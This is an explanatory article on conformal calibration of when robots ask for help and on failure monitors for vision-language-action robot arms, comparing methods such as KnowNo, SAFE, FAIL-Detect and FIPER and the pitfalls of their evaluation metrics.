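Tasks with several steps need a different calibration. If a robot made three independent choices and each was right 85% of the time, only 61% of runs would be free of errors. In practice the choices aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as one example and give it the lowest score that the right option received at any step. If the right options scored 0.70, 0.35 and 0.50, the run's score is 0.35. The team ranks these run scores to find one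 threshold for every step. If the right option's lowest score in a new run reaches the threshold, its other scores do too, so the right option is on every list.

The calibration runs contain only correct earlier steps, whereas a robot in use will sometimes make a mistake and end up in a situation that those runs never reached. The bound still holds because a run counts as a failure at the first mistake, so later steps can't raise the failure rate. But a longer task has more chances of containing a low score, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often at every step, including the easy ones.

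### Asking too often

A stricter target also lowers the threshold. In the bowl example, a 95% target would lower it to 0.04, and the robot would then ask whether the person wants the plastic bowl in the recycling bin. An obvious objection to KnowNo is that a user who wants very few errors will get a robot that asks constantly. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues note in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* that a robot may annoy people if it asks too often or at the wrong times, and may fail to complete its tasks if it asks too rarely.

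Allen Ren says in Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) that the robot should ask for enough help to reach the success rate the user wants, while keeping the total as low as possible. A user would accept far fewer errors from a surgical robot than from one tidying a living room. In support of their method, Ren and colleagues cite an existing theorem that, if the scores are true probabilities, no other method that meets the target produces shorter lists on average.

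This is only a partial answer, because a shorter average list doesn't always mean fewer questions. Suppose one method leaves two options in each of two cases, while another leaves one option in the first case and four in the second. The first method averages 2 options against 2.5, but it asks in both cases, while the second asks in only one. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave minimising the number of questions to future work.

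The scores may also be far from true probabilities, in which case the threshold preserves the success rate by making the robot ask for help more often. When the team replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the new model was biased towards the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. KnowNo still planned correctly in 87% of the kitchen scenarios, but its help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

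Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, argue that the help rate is misleading on its own, since a robot should ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous. They measure two errors separately: the overask rate, which is the share of clear tasks in which the robot is uncertain, and the overstep rate, which is the share of the robot's confident choices that are wrong. They show examples of KnowNo making both errors at an 85% target. They also point out that a bad question can count as a full success under the usual success rate. If someone wants a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite or an apple, the robot succeeds because the right drink is on the list.

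An example from Ren and colleagues shows that lucky guesses count as successes. Someone asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer, and the kitchen had a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer. This happened to be what the person wanted, but the team attributed the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers.

Liang and colleagues treat the choice between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave as clear once safety is considered. On that view, a better robot wouldn't ask the best-known question in this research. Their method gives the language model a collection of solved tasks with explanations, and the model reasons from the three most similar ones before scoring the options. They found that, with calibration afterwards, the robot could keep its success guarantee while asking fewer needless questions. Improving the scores is a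 more promising remedy than loosening the success target, which would reduce questions by allowing more mistakes.

### An unclear instruction or an impossible task

Sometimes the robot understands the instruction but can't carry it out, and then a question about what the person wants won't help. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a method called uncertainty-aware policy steering that separates the two problems. The robot's control network proposes ten possible movement sequences, and a second network predicts what the cameras would show after each one. A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing, and another model scores them against the instruction along with "none of the above". A conformal threshold then decides what happens:

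- If one movement remains, the robot performs it.
- If several options remain, the robot asks the person what they want, adds the answer to the instruction and scores the options again.
- If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take over with a hand controller, and the team later uses the corrections to train a small additional network.

KnowNo requires at least one acceptable option on its list, but Yuan and colleagues require all of them, so that the robot asks which bin the person wants instead of guessing. Two options can't both score above 0.5, so the threshold has to be fairly low for both to make the list. In their calibration data, it falls between 0.3 and 0.5.

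Overconfident scores would push the threshold lower still and cause needless questions. To prevent this, the team has the model first list what the person might want, with a probability for each, and then score the outcomes under each possibility. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements end at the right-hand hole. A model asked directly will strongly favour that hole, but if it first lists the possibility that the user may be left-handed, it gives some probability to "none of the above".

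The team tested the method on a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes, and on a simulated task with a nut and a peg. They used 80 instructions for calibration and 40 for testing, with an 85% target. Half of the instructions were ambiguous. For 10 of the 40 clear instructions in the real-robot calibration set, none of the proposed movements would have put the object where the user asked. KnowNo assumes that such cases don't occur.

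In the cup task, an earlier method chose among the proposals without a calibrated threshold. It improved on the control network alone by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Adding the threshold and the questions gained another 15 points on the ambiguous instructions. After training on the human corrections, the robot succeeded in 85% of the cup trials overall. It did somewhat worse on the other tasks, where contact between the parts was hard to predict.

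Yuan and colleagues also measured the share of time steps in which a person had to help, and compared their method with two others. In one, a person watches and takes over whenever they see fit. In the other, the robot asks for help when several copies of its control network disagree.

| Task | Policy steering | Person decides when to step in | Robot asks when networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
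| Cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The networks may disagree because there are several good ways to pick up a cup, which explains many of the extra requests in the last column. The comparison with human judgement is harder to interpret because the team counts a question as a single time step, although reading and answering it surely takes longer, and doesn't count the attention of a person who watches the whole run. The method's guarantee assumes that the predicted images and their descriptions are correct, so an error in either can make an impossible task look possible.

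### Doubt in the movements themselves

Vision-language-action models don't normally offer a handful of options to choose from, but many write movements as tokens, coded pieces that the network selects one after another, each with a probability. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses two simple token-level scores as baselines. One is the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 1.2 for 0.3. The other is the entropy of the network's probabilities for all possible tokens.

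Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) used scores of this kind in *INSIGHT* to decide when a robot should ask for help. They point out that KnowNo doesn't transfer directly, because the model produces long token sequences of varying length and a movement often goes wrong gradually. For every token from the model π0-FAST, they recorded the two scores above and two estimates of uncertainty, one for ambiguity in the data and one for gaps in the model's knowledge. A small network then took the whole sequence for one step as input and estimated whether the robot needed help.

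They trained the network either with strong labels, for which an expert judged at every step whether the proposed movement would advance the task, or with weak labels, which recorded only whether each rollout succeeded. The main data were 160 rollouts in which a robot arm attempted tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot. For comparison, the team set conformal thresholds on a single number per step, such as entropy, aiming to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

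Judged against the expert's labels, the network trained on strong labels classified 88.7% of steps correctly and the entropy threshold 48.4%. Only about 27% of the steps needed help, so a robot that never asked would have scored about 73%. The threshold's errors were mostly unnecessary requests. It caught 82% of the steps that needed help, as the team had set it to do, and the trained network caught 78%. But only 32% of the threshold's requests were justified, compared with about 80% of the trained network's.

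The network trained on weak labels caught only about 19% of the steps that needed help, but it interrupted successful runs much less often. In tests of timing, Karli and colleagues found that it made 0.12 requests per successful run, compared with 0.71 for the network trained on strong labels. In failed runs, it first asked for help at step 7.9 on average, while the other network first asked at step 5.6. Which network is better depends on how much harm a late request could do. A two-step delay may not matter if the robot is reaching for a carrot, but it could if the robot is already tipping the pot.

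Strong labels require an expert to judge every step. The trained network also lost much of its advantage when the scene changed. In 469 rollouts with new object positions and unfamiliar objects, it flagged only 43% of the steps that needed help. The entropy threshold calibrated on strong labels still flagged 75%, but fewer than half of its requests for help were justified.

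## Robot-arm failure monitors calibrated on successful runs

The kitchen robots mostly asked before they moved, but a monitor for a moving arm has to detect at every step whether the attempt is still going well, usually without a list of options to compare. Several research teams set their thresholds using only successful runs, as in the conformal method described earlier, even when they had some failed runs for training the score.

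### A score from inside the network

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which may have to attempt tasks that nobody has tested. Before a VLA produces a movement, it turns the camera images and the instruction into long lists of numbers called features. SAFE takes the features from the network's last layer and combines them into one list per step. When these lists were plotted in two dimensions for π0-FAST in simulation, failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region. In one run, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. On a real arm, successes and failures were much less clearly separated in the plots.

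A small network then converts the features into a failure score. The team tried two versions:

- The MLP version, a simple feed-forward network, gives each step a number between 0 and 1 and adds the numbers up as the run goes on. After 100 steps the score can be anything from 0 to 100.
- The LSTM version, a network with a running memory of earlier steps, gives a score that always stays between 0 and 1.

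If the score rises above the threshold for that step, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. The monitor runs in less than a millisecond per step, under 1% of the time π0-FAST takes to choose a movement.

Gu and colleagues trained the score on both successful and failed rollouts, but their labels recorded only how each rollout ended. Training therefore pushes the score up at every step of a failed run, including the steps before anything went wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object that this mislabels many normal movements. If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then fails to place it in a bowl, the good grasp counts as part of the failure. Their own method mainly compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one, so it doesn't need to assume that every step of a failed run was bad. In a test with the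 VLA OpenVLA, this raised balanced accuracy by 19 percentage points over uniform labels. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone.)

### Scores that need no failed runs

Nobody can list all the ways a robot might fail. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one control network to put a square nut on a peg, and it dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up. Their system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs and treats a departure from them as a warning.

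The team compared several scores. The most consistent one, called logpZO, uses a network that learns to transform observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation tends to land further from zero, and the score is the square of that distance. Another good score came from random network distillation, which trains a network on successful runs to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The predictions get worse on unfamiliar data, so the prediction error can serve as a failure score.

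Two other monitors, Sentinel and FIPER, also need no failed runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel as a way to monitor both consistency and progress. Many robots plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. One part of Sentinel, called STAC, measures how much the plans differ where they overlap. The other part uses a vision-language model to check from the video whether the task is progressing, because a robot can consistently do the wrong thing. FIPER, published in 2025 by Ralf Römer and others, combines random network distillation on camera features with a measure of how widely the robot's possible next movements are spread.

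Scores of this kind can confuse an unfamiliar situation with a failing one. That may be acceptable for a robot that repeats one task, but people buy general-purpose robots partly to handle new situations. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues now write in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) that a change in the observations is not a reliable sign of coming failure in such robots. Their newer score measures disagreement among several versions of the control network, and its overall detection accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. Xu and colleagues report that their learned scores had a different weakness, sometimes relying on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the camera images.

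### From step scores to a threshold for the run

A threshold that successful runs exceed at only 1% of steps is too low for a long task. At that rate, 300 independent checks would interrupt about 95% of successful runs, because 0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.05. Real scores usually change gradually from step to step, so false alarms tend to cluster in fewer runs, but the designer can't work out how many fewer from the 1% figure alone.

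Making the limit stricter at each step takes a lot of data. To keep the total below 5% without assuming independence, the designer could divide 5% by 300 and allow a false-alarm rate of 1 in 6,000 at each step. Setting a conformal threshold that strict for even one step takes at least 5,999 successful runs. The usual methods avoid this by reducing each run to one number before setting the threshold.

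The simplest such number is the run's highest score. The conformal rule described earlier uses the highest scores from the calibration runs to set one constant threshold. The limit on false alarms then applies to the whole run, however closely its steps are related.

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most erratic part of a normal run. Scores often rise when the gripper touches an object and fall again while the arm carries it, and a threshold that tolerates the grasp may miss trouble during the carrying. SAFE and FAIL-Detect both use a band that varies with time instead. Xu and colleagues construct it as follows:

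1. Divide the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. Use the first group to compute the mean score μ(t) at each step t, and a spread s(t). In the adaptive version, s(t) is the largest deviation from the mean at that step, after leaving out the most extreme runs.
3. For each run in the second group, compute (score − μ(t)) / s(t) at every step and keep the largest value, D.
4. Rank the D values and choose a cut-off h that a new successful run will exceed with probability at most α.
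5. Set the threshold at step t to μ(t) + h × s(t).

A run crosses this band at some step if and only if its D exceeds h. D is again one number per run, so the same ranking argument limits false alarms over the whole run.

In this invented example h is 1.5, and a constant threshold on the same scores would be 7:

| Part of the run | Mean score | Spread | Band | Score in a new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
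| Reaching | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Grasping | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Carrying | 2 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 4 |

The new run has a higher score while grasping than while carrying, but only the carrying score is unusual for that stage. The band therefore raises an alarm during carrying, but the constant threshold doesn't.

The band works best when successful runs proceed at a similar pace. If the arm reaches the object late but grasps it normally, the usual grasping score of 4 may occur at a step where the band has already dropped to 2.75, causing a false alarm. The guarantee still limits how often this happens among runs like the calibration runs, but meeting it requires a wider band, which makes real failures harder to catch.

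Sentinel originally raised an alarm when the running total of its STAC score crossed a constant threshold. When Xu and colleagues replaced that threshold with a time-varying band, the alarm in the nut-and-peg task came at step 119 on average instead of step 352. Successful runs took 151 steps on average, so the original alarm came long after a normal run would have finished. The band raised alarms sooner in all eight simulated settings, but in three of them it lowered weighted accuracy, a measure that gives more weight to the rarer outcome.

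Huang and colleagues found that the constant threshold caught more failures in their surgical tests. With the wrist camera, a band caught 87.5% of the failures, compared with 95.6% for the constant threshold, but it removed the few false alarms. For a score that measured the spread of planned movements, switching from the constant threshold to the band reduced detection from 29.4% to 10.0% and raised false alarms from none to 17.5%. A designer should try both thresholds on some failed runs, even if the monitor doesn't need any for calibration.

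### What SAFE and FAIL-Detect caught

The two systems had rather different jobs, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| | SAFE | FAIL-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| What controls the robot | A VLA that handles many tasks | A separate control network for each task |
| Simulated tasks | Ten long tasks with varied objects, and eight shorter ones such as opening a drawer | Putting a nut on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms, assembling a frame |
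| Real robot | One Franka arm, 13 tasks | Two Franka arms, 2 tasks |
| Failed runs used in training | Yes | No |

Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures on the real arm for each task, such as closing a door, putting a lid on a pot or unfolding a cloth. On tasks used in training, the MLP version of SAFE had an AUROC of 86.8%, meaning that a random failed run scored higher than a random successful one 86.8% of the time. The best alternative, which measured distances to stored features from earlier successes and failures, had 80.4%. On new tasks, SAFE's AUROC fell to 64.2%. In simulation, the best version of SAFE averaged 82.3% on familiar tasks and the best distance measure averaged 81.3%, so most of the useful information was already in the features.

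AUROC describes the ranking of runs and doesn't depend on a threshold. Park and colleagues tested SAFE at actual thresholds, averaging the results for false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. Those are loose limits for a working robot, since the highest would allow a quarter of good runs to stop. On familiar simulated tasks, the balanced accuracies were:

| Monitor | Controlling OpenVLA | Controlling π0 |
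|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP version | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| FAIL-Detect's logpZO score | 65.8% | 78.6% |
| Sentinel's STAC score | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Park and colleagues' method | 85.2% | 88.5% |

SAFE didn't outperform logpZO in every test. On a real xArm 6 robot, SAFE's MLP version scored 99.2% to logpZO's 69.9% on familiar tasks with cubes, but 78.4% to logpZO's 89.5% on familiar kitchen tasks. The comparison also doesn't show how much failure data helps, because Park and colleagues gave logpZO failed runs as well.

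Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot in their own tests without failure data. These are averages of the best score in each setting, so a team that had to choose one score beforehand would probably do somewhat worse. The real-robot figure also comes from few failures. Under normal conditions, the robot failed to fold the towel correctly in only two of 50 runs.

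The alarms often came at sensible moments. FAIL-Detect's score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper and when the hammer fell during a handover. In most settings, the average alarm came before a successful run would have finished. In the nut task, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC took 1.45 seconds because it sampled 256 possible plans each time. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their real-robot tests because it was so slow.

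To judge SAFE's timing, Gu and colleagues asked people to watch recordings of failed runs and mark when they would have stepped in. The monitor often raised an alarm before that point. With π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged about 40% of the failures after just one step. A robot can hardly have made a mistake by then, so the score must reflect something else, perhaps a difficult task or starting position. Such early alarms could help decide when to ask a person before the robot begins, but they are weak evidence that the monitor can detect a grasp going wrong.

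Neither team's results show a single best false-alarm limit. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit from 1% to 20% for random network distillation, weighted accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.58 on the frame-assembly task but fell from 0.90 to 0.79 on the hammer task with a displaced camera. They recommend a lower limit where false alarms have serious consequences, which is consistent with the cost rule.

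### A threshold set by one run

Huang and colleagues used 19 calibration runs for each surgical task. With that many runs, the threshold is the largest peak, so a single moment in one run sets the alarm level for picking up a needle or pulling back tissue. If the team discarded that run because it looked odd and used the next-highest peak, the expected false-alarm rate would double from 1 in 20 to 2 in 20.

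Xu and colleagues had even less data in one hardware setting, where they used four successful runs to estimate the mean and ten to set the width of the band. Ten runs can't support a false-alarm limit below 1 in 11, or 9.1%. In simulation, where runs are easier to collect, they used 269 for the mean and 629 for the width on the nut task.

Detection with the wrist camera varied little in the surgical study, despite the small calibration set. Huang and colleagues redivided their successful runs into calibration and test sets 500 times, and detection averaged 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. This suggests that most failures scored well above the successes. False alarms varied more when the team retrained the underlying model from four random starting points, averaging 4.7% with a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

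A monitor that separates successes from failures less clearly would leave less room for error in the threshold, and the conformal guarantee wouldn't show the difference because it doesn't cover missed failures. In the surgical study, the team calibrated the fixed camera to the same 5% limit as the wrist camera. The fixed camera raised no false alarms in 80 good runs, but it caught only 46.2% of the failures. When the task was to place a ring over a post, it missed all 20 runs with an insecure grasp, while the wrist camera caught all 20. Collecting more successful runs would set the fixed camera's false-alarm rate more precisely, but it wouldn't make those grasps any more visible.

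The type of failure also affected detection. The team caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper or covering the view with simulated blood. The wrist camera detected 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the 90 that happened on their own, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use. It detected failures an average of 0.98 seconds after they began, not counting those it missed. It took 0.07 seconds to detect simulated blood in the needle task and 3.44 seconds to detect a needle in an unfamiliar starting position, which is a long delay if the instrument is still moving.

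### A clock with no sensors

Many robot tests stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failing robot continue until a time limit. If an alarm at any moment counts as a detection, a monitor can score well by raising an alarm only after successful runs would have ended. Gu and colleagues noticed this problem in their simulated tasks, where a score that counted elapsed time would have separated successes from failures perfectly. They therefore cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing AUROC.

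Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, measured how much this problem affects published results. They built a "clock" that uses no sensor data and whose failure score is just the number of steps so far. They gave it the same calibration and alarm rules as existing monitors, including FIPER on five tasks.

On PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. FIPER detected 98.3% of the failures but raised false alarms in 55.9% of the successful runs. The clock detected every failure and raised false alarms in only 5.9% of the successful runs. Every failed run lasted the full 38 steps, and nearly all successful runs ended before the clock's alarm.

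The highest balanced accuracy that any clock can reach follows from the run lengths alone. A clock that raises its alarm after τ steps does so in every longer run and in no others. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful runs that have ended by then, and F_F(τ) the share of failed runs. The clock leaves F_S(τ) of the successes alone and catches 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures, so

balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)].

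The ceiling is the largest value of this expression over all possible alarm times. Suppose five successful runs end after 18, 20, 22, 25 and 33 steps. Four failed runs continue to a limit of 40, and one ends after 24 because the object falls off the table. These are some of the possible alarm times:

| Alarm after | Successes left alone | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
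|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 22 steps | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 25 steps | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 33 steps | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The ceiling is 0.90, for a device that would work equally well with its camera unplugged.

The last column shows time-weighted accuracy, in which the credit for catching a failure falls linearly from 1 at step 0 to 0 at step 39. The clock raises its alarm after 33 steps, so each failure it catches earns 1 − 33/39, or about 0.15. Its time-weighted accuracy is therefore ½ × (0.8 × 0.15 + 1), or 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

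Time-weighted accuracy also resisted the clock in the FIPER tests:

| Task | FIPER, balanced | Clock, balanced | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

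The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks, but never beat its time-weighted accuracy. On PushT, the gap between the two measures implies that the clock raised its alarm about 90% of the way to the time limit, and FIPER about a third of the way. On stacking, the clock never raised a useful alarm because its threshold came from the successful calibration runs. A threshold set with knowledge of the test runs could have done far better.

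Time-weighted accuracy doesn't rule out every such trick. Li and colleagues calculated that the best possible clock would beat FIPER on this measure too, by 0.646 to 0.617 on stacking and 0.570 to 0.554 on PushT. A designer couldn't know the clock's best setting in advance, because it depends on the lengths of the test runs.

Sentinel's results have a similar problem. Its main setting adds up the STAC score over the run, and this total grows with time whether or not anything is wrong. Under Sentinel's own alarm rule, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.89 to 1.00 in the sets of runs large enough to interpret. On a real robot pushing a chair, the clock scored 0.90, versions of STAC scored 0.75 to 0.85, and a vision-language model scored 0.95. That test had only ten successes and ten failures, so the vision-language model's lead could easily be chance. SAFE's MLP version also adds up its score,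 which is a good reason to give it a time-varying threshold.

To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new simulated episodes with NVIDIA's GR00T model, following a plan they had fixed in advance. They varied only the rule for ending a run. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500, no better than chance, when every run lasted the same time, and 0.965 when runs stopped at success.

A time limit is still a reasonable safeguard. An arm that has spent far longer on a task than any successful run probably should stop, and a timer is easy to add. A monitor that uses cameras and a neural network needs to do better than the timer, preferably while the run can still be rescued. One way to check is to compare only runs that are still going at the same moment, since a timer would give them all the same score. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 on sorting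 and 0.601 on stacking, both better than chance. On PushT it was 0.533, and FIPER wasn't clearly better than chance on that task at any of the moments tested. It is also useful to compare alarm times with the average length of a successful run, as Xu and colleagues did, because a timer that goes off before most successful runs have finished would interrupt most of them.

Cutting runs to equal length, as Gu and colleagues did, stops elapsed time from predicting failure within each task. But a monitor can still score well by recognising the task, because some tasks in their simulated data fail much more often than others. Li and colleagues found that a predictor given only the task and its failure rate in other runs had an AUROC of 0.843 across the ten tasks. That predictor would be useless on a new task, and it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Li and colleagues didn't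 rerun SAFE's trained monitors, so it's unknown how much those relied on recognising the task.

Li and colleagues also tested how much camera features improve a monitor that already has the elapsed time, the robot's position and its movements. In 1,248 simulated runs with a carrot or a spoon, camera features raised AUROC by 0.0035, well below the 0.02 they had set beforehand as a worthwhile gain. The robot's movements already depend on its camera images, so the monitor gets some visual information even without camera features. The result covers only one visual method and two tasks, but it gives designers a reason to try a monitor without camera features first.

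## Robot-arm thresholds moved to changed scenes

A robot arm calibrated in one kitchen may later work in another, where its failure scores are different. Suppose the scores of successful runs in the first kitchen follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designers set the threshold at 1.645, which 5% of these runs exceed. Failed runs have the same spread and a mean of 3, so about 91% of them cross the threshold.

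| What changes | Threshold | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.645 | 5% | 91% |
| Successful runs rise to mean 1 | 1.645 | 26% | 91% |
| Failed runs fall to mean 2 | 1.645 | 5% | 64% |
| Both groups rise by 1 | 1.645 | 26% | 99% |
| Both groups rise by 1 | 2.645 | 5% | 91% |
| Successful runs rise to mean 1 | 2.645 | 5% | 64% |

If both groups of scores rise by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount restores the original performance. If the two groups move closer together, a new threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

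In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) built a monitor in the style of SAFE, which reads a failure score from inside the robot's control network. They chose a threshold meant to stop 5% of successful runs. On held-out tasks in simulation, the monitor stopped 26.5% of them, averaged over three training runs, although its scores still generally ranked failures above successes.

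### A good score with a misplaced threshold

Lee and Har tested thresholds under changed conditions on a larger scale. Their score, PFD, measures disagreement between slightly altered copies of the control network. For each of four groups of simulated tasks, they set the threshold on 50 successful runs in the original scenes. They then applied it unchanged to three altered versions of each group, in which the objects had moved, the surroundings had changed, or the objects had a different colour, texture or size. Each of the 12 resulting test suites had 500 runs, for a total of 6,000. They used a constant threshold instead of a time-varying band because a changed scene can alter the robot's pace.

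PFD had the highest averages of the five scores they compared, with an AUROC of 0.866 and a balanced accuracy of 0.760. Individual results varied much more:

| Test | Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spatial" tasks, new surroundings | PCA-KMeans | 0.948 | 0.682 |
| "Spatial" tasks, new surroundings | PFD | 0.823 | 0.727 |
| "Spatial" tasks, objects moved | PFD | 0.961 | 0.902 |
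| "Object" tasks, objects moved | PFD | 0.640 | 0.613 |
| Real arm, cup of a new colour | Random network distillation | 0.948 | 0.908 |

PCA-KMeans measures how far the network's internal features lie from clusters of features recorded in successful runs. In the new surroundings it ranked runs better than any other score, but its alarms were less accurate than PFD's. Lee and Har mark this result in their table because the monitor either caught fewer than 40% of the failures or raised no alarm in fewer than 40% of the successful runs. The two shares average 68.2%, so the higher one must have been above 96%, which means the threshold was far too high or far too low.

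The AUROC also shows how much a better threshold would have gained. For an AUROC of A, some threshold must reach a balanced accuracy of at least

1 − √((1 − A) / 2),

because a curve of detections against false alarms can't enclose that much area while staying close to the diagonal. With A at 0.948, this minimum is 0.839. The misplaced threshold therefore cost at least 0.157 in balanced accuracy, and a few dozen successful runs in the new surroundings might have recovered much of it.

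New calibration runs would hardly have helped PFD on the "Object" tasks with moved objects, because it needed a score that better separated failures from successes. If the scores for failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, PFD's AUROC of 0.640 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.60 with any threshold, and PFD already had 0.613.

A threshold can still work well after the scene changes, as it did in the test on a real arm. Lee and Har calibrated on 20 successful runs with a green cup and tested on 50 runs with a black one, only 20 of which were failures. Random network distillation had the same AUROC as PCA-KMeans did in the new surroundings, but its balanced accuracy was 0.908. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar features may be more closely linked to failure when a robot does only one task in a fairly fixed setting.

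*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compared failure detectors on recordings of tasks such as setting a table and sorting waste, first by their raw scores and then with conformal thresholds. The existing methods ranked differently in the two comparisons, so a designer can't choose a monitor by AUROC alone.

### Calibrating on altered scenes

Designers can also alter the scenes on purpose before deploying the robot. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) put extra objects on the table, changed the background and reworded the instructions. In one real-robot task, they changed "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl" and placed a marker or a soft toy nearby. They ran the robot again under these conditions and added the runs to the data used to train SAFE's score, set its threshold, or both.

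The real-robot tests used a Franka arm and included larger changes, such as new tasks, unfamiliar objects, different lighting and new starting positions. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught:

| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
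| SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Altered scenes in training only | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Altered scenes in calibration only | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Altered scenes in both (SAFECAST) | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings. But a rule that always predicts failure beat SAFE on both real-robot policies and beat SAFECAST on one of them.

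F1 is partly to blame for this odd result. If TP is the number of failures caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed failures, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 doesn't count successful runs that the monitor leaves alone, so letting a good robot work doesn't directly raise the score. When a share p of the runs fail, always predicting failure gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). The values in the first row therefore imply that about 58% of the π0 test runs and 62% of the π0-FAST runs failed on the real arm. If only 1% had failed, the same rule would have scored 0.02. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50 in every case, and a robot that stopped whenever the rule predicted failure would never finish a task.

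Both monitors still did poorly with π0. The table averages scores across nine false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%, most of them far too loose for a working robot. At the 10% limit, SAFE's F1 with π0 was 0.169 and SAFECAST's was 0.303. With so many failures in the test, scores that low mean both monitors missed most of them. No version reached 0.732 at any limit the team tried.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an area under the curve, which rose from 0.263 to 0.381 for π0 and from 0.550 to 0.666 for π0-FAST. They computed it only over the range of false-alarm rates that their thresholds produced. A method that always predicts failure scores 0 on this measure instead of the usual 0.5, so the figures aren't comparable with AUROC values from other studies.

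More variety in the calibration runs can make a threshold less sensitive. At a 5% false-alarm limit, using altered scenes only in calibration lowered F1 in all four settings, probably because the more varied successes included higher scores, which raised the threshold. Adding every kind of alteration the team could devise was generally less effective than adding just extra objects and reworded instructions. A designer should therefore choose alterations the robot is likely to meet. The team doesn't claim the method restores the conformal guarantee, and it may still fail when changes fall outside the practised range.

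Some of the extra runs can come from simulation. One score was trained on simulated runs, and its threshold was set using runs of the real arm in altered scenes. It had an average F1 of 0.523 in real tests, compared with 0.478 when training and threshold setting both used only real runs.

### Slow drift

A threshold can also go out of date while the robot stays in the same room. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, studied a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They warn that hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the surroundings and in operator behaviour weaken the conformal guarantee, and that robots used for long periods will need new or adaptive calibration.

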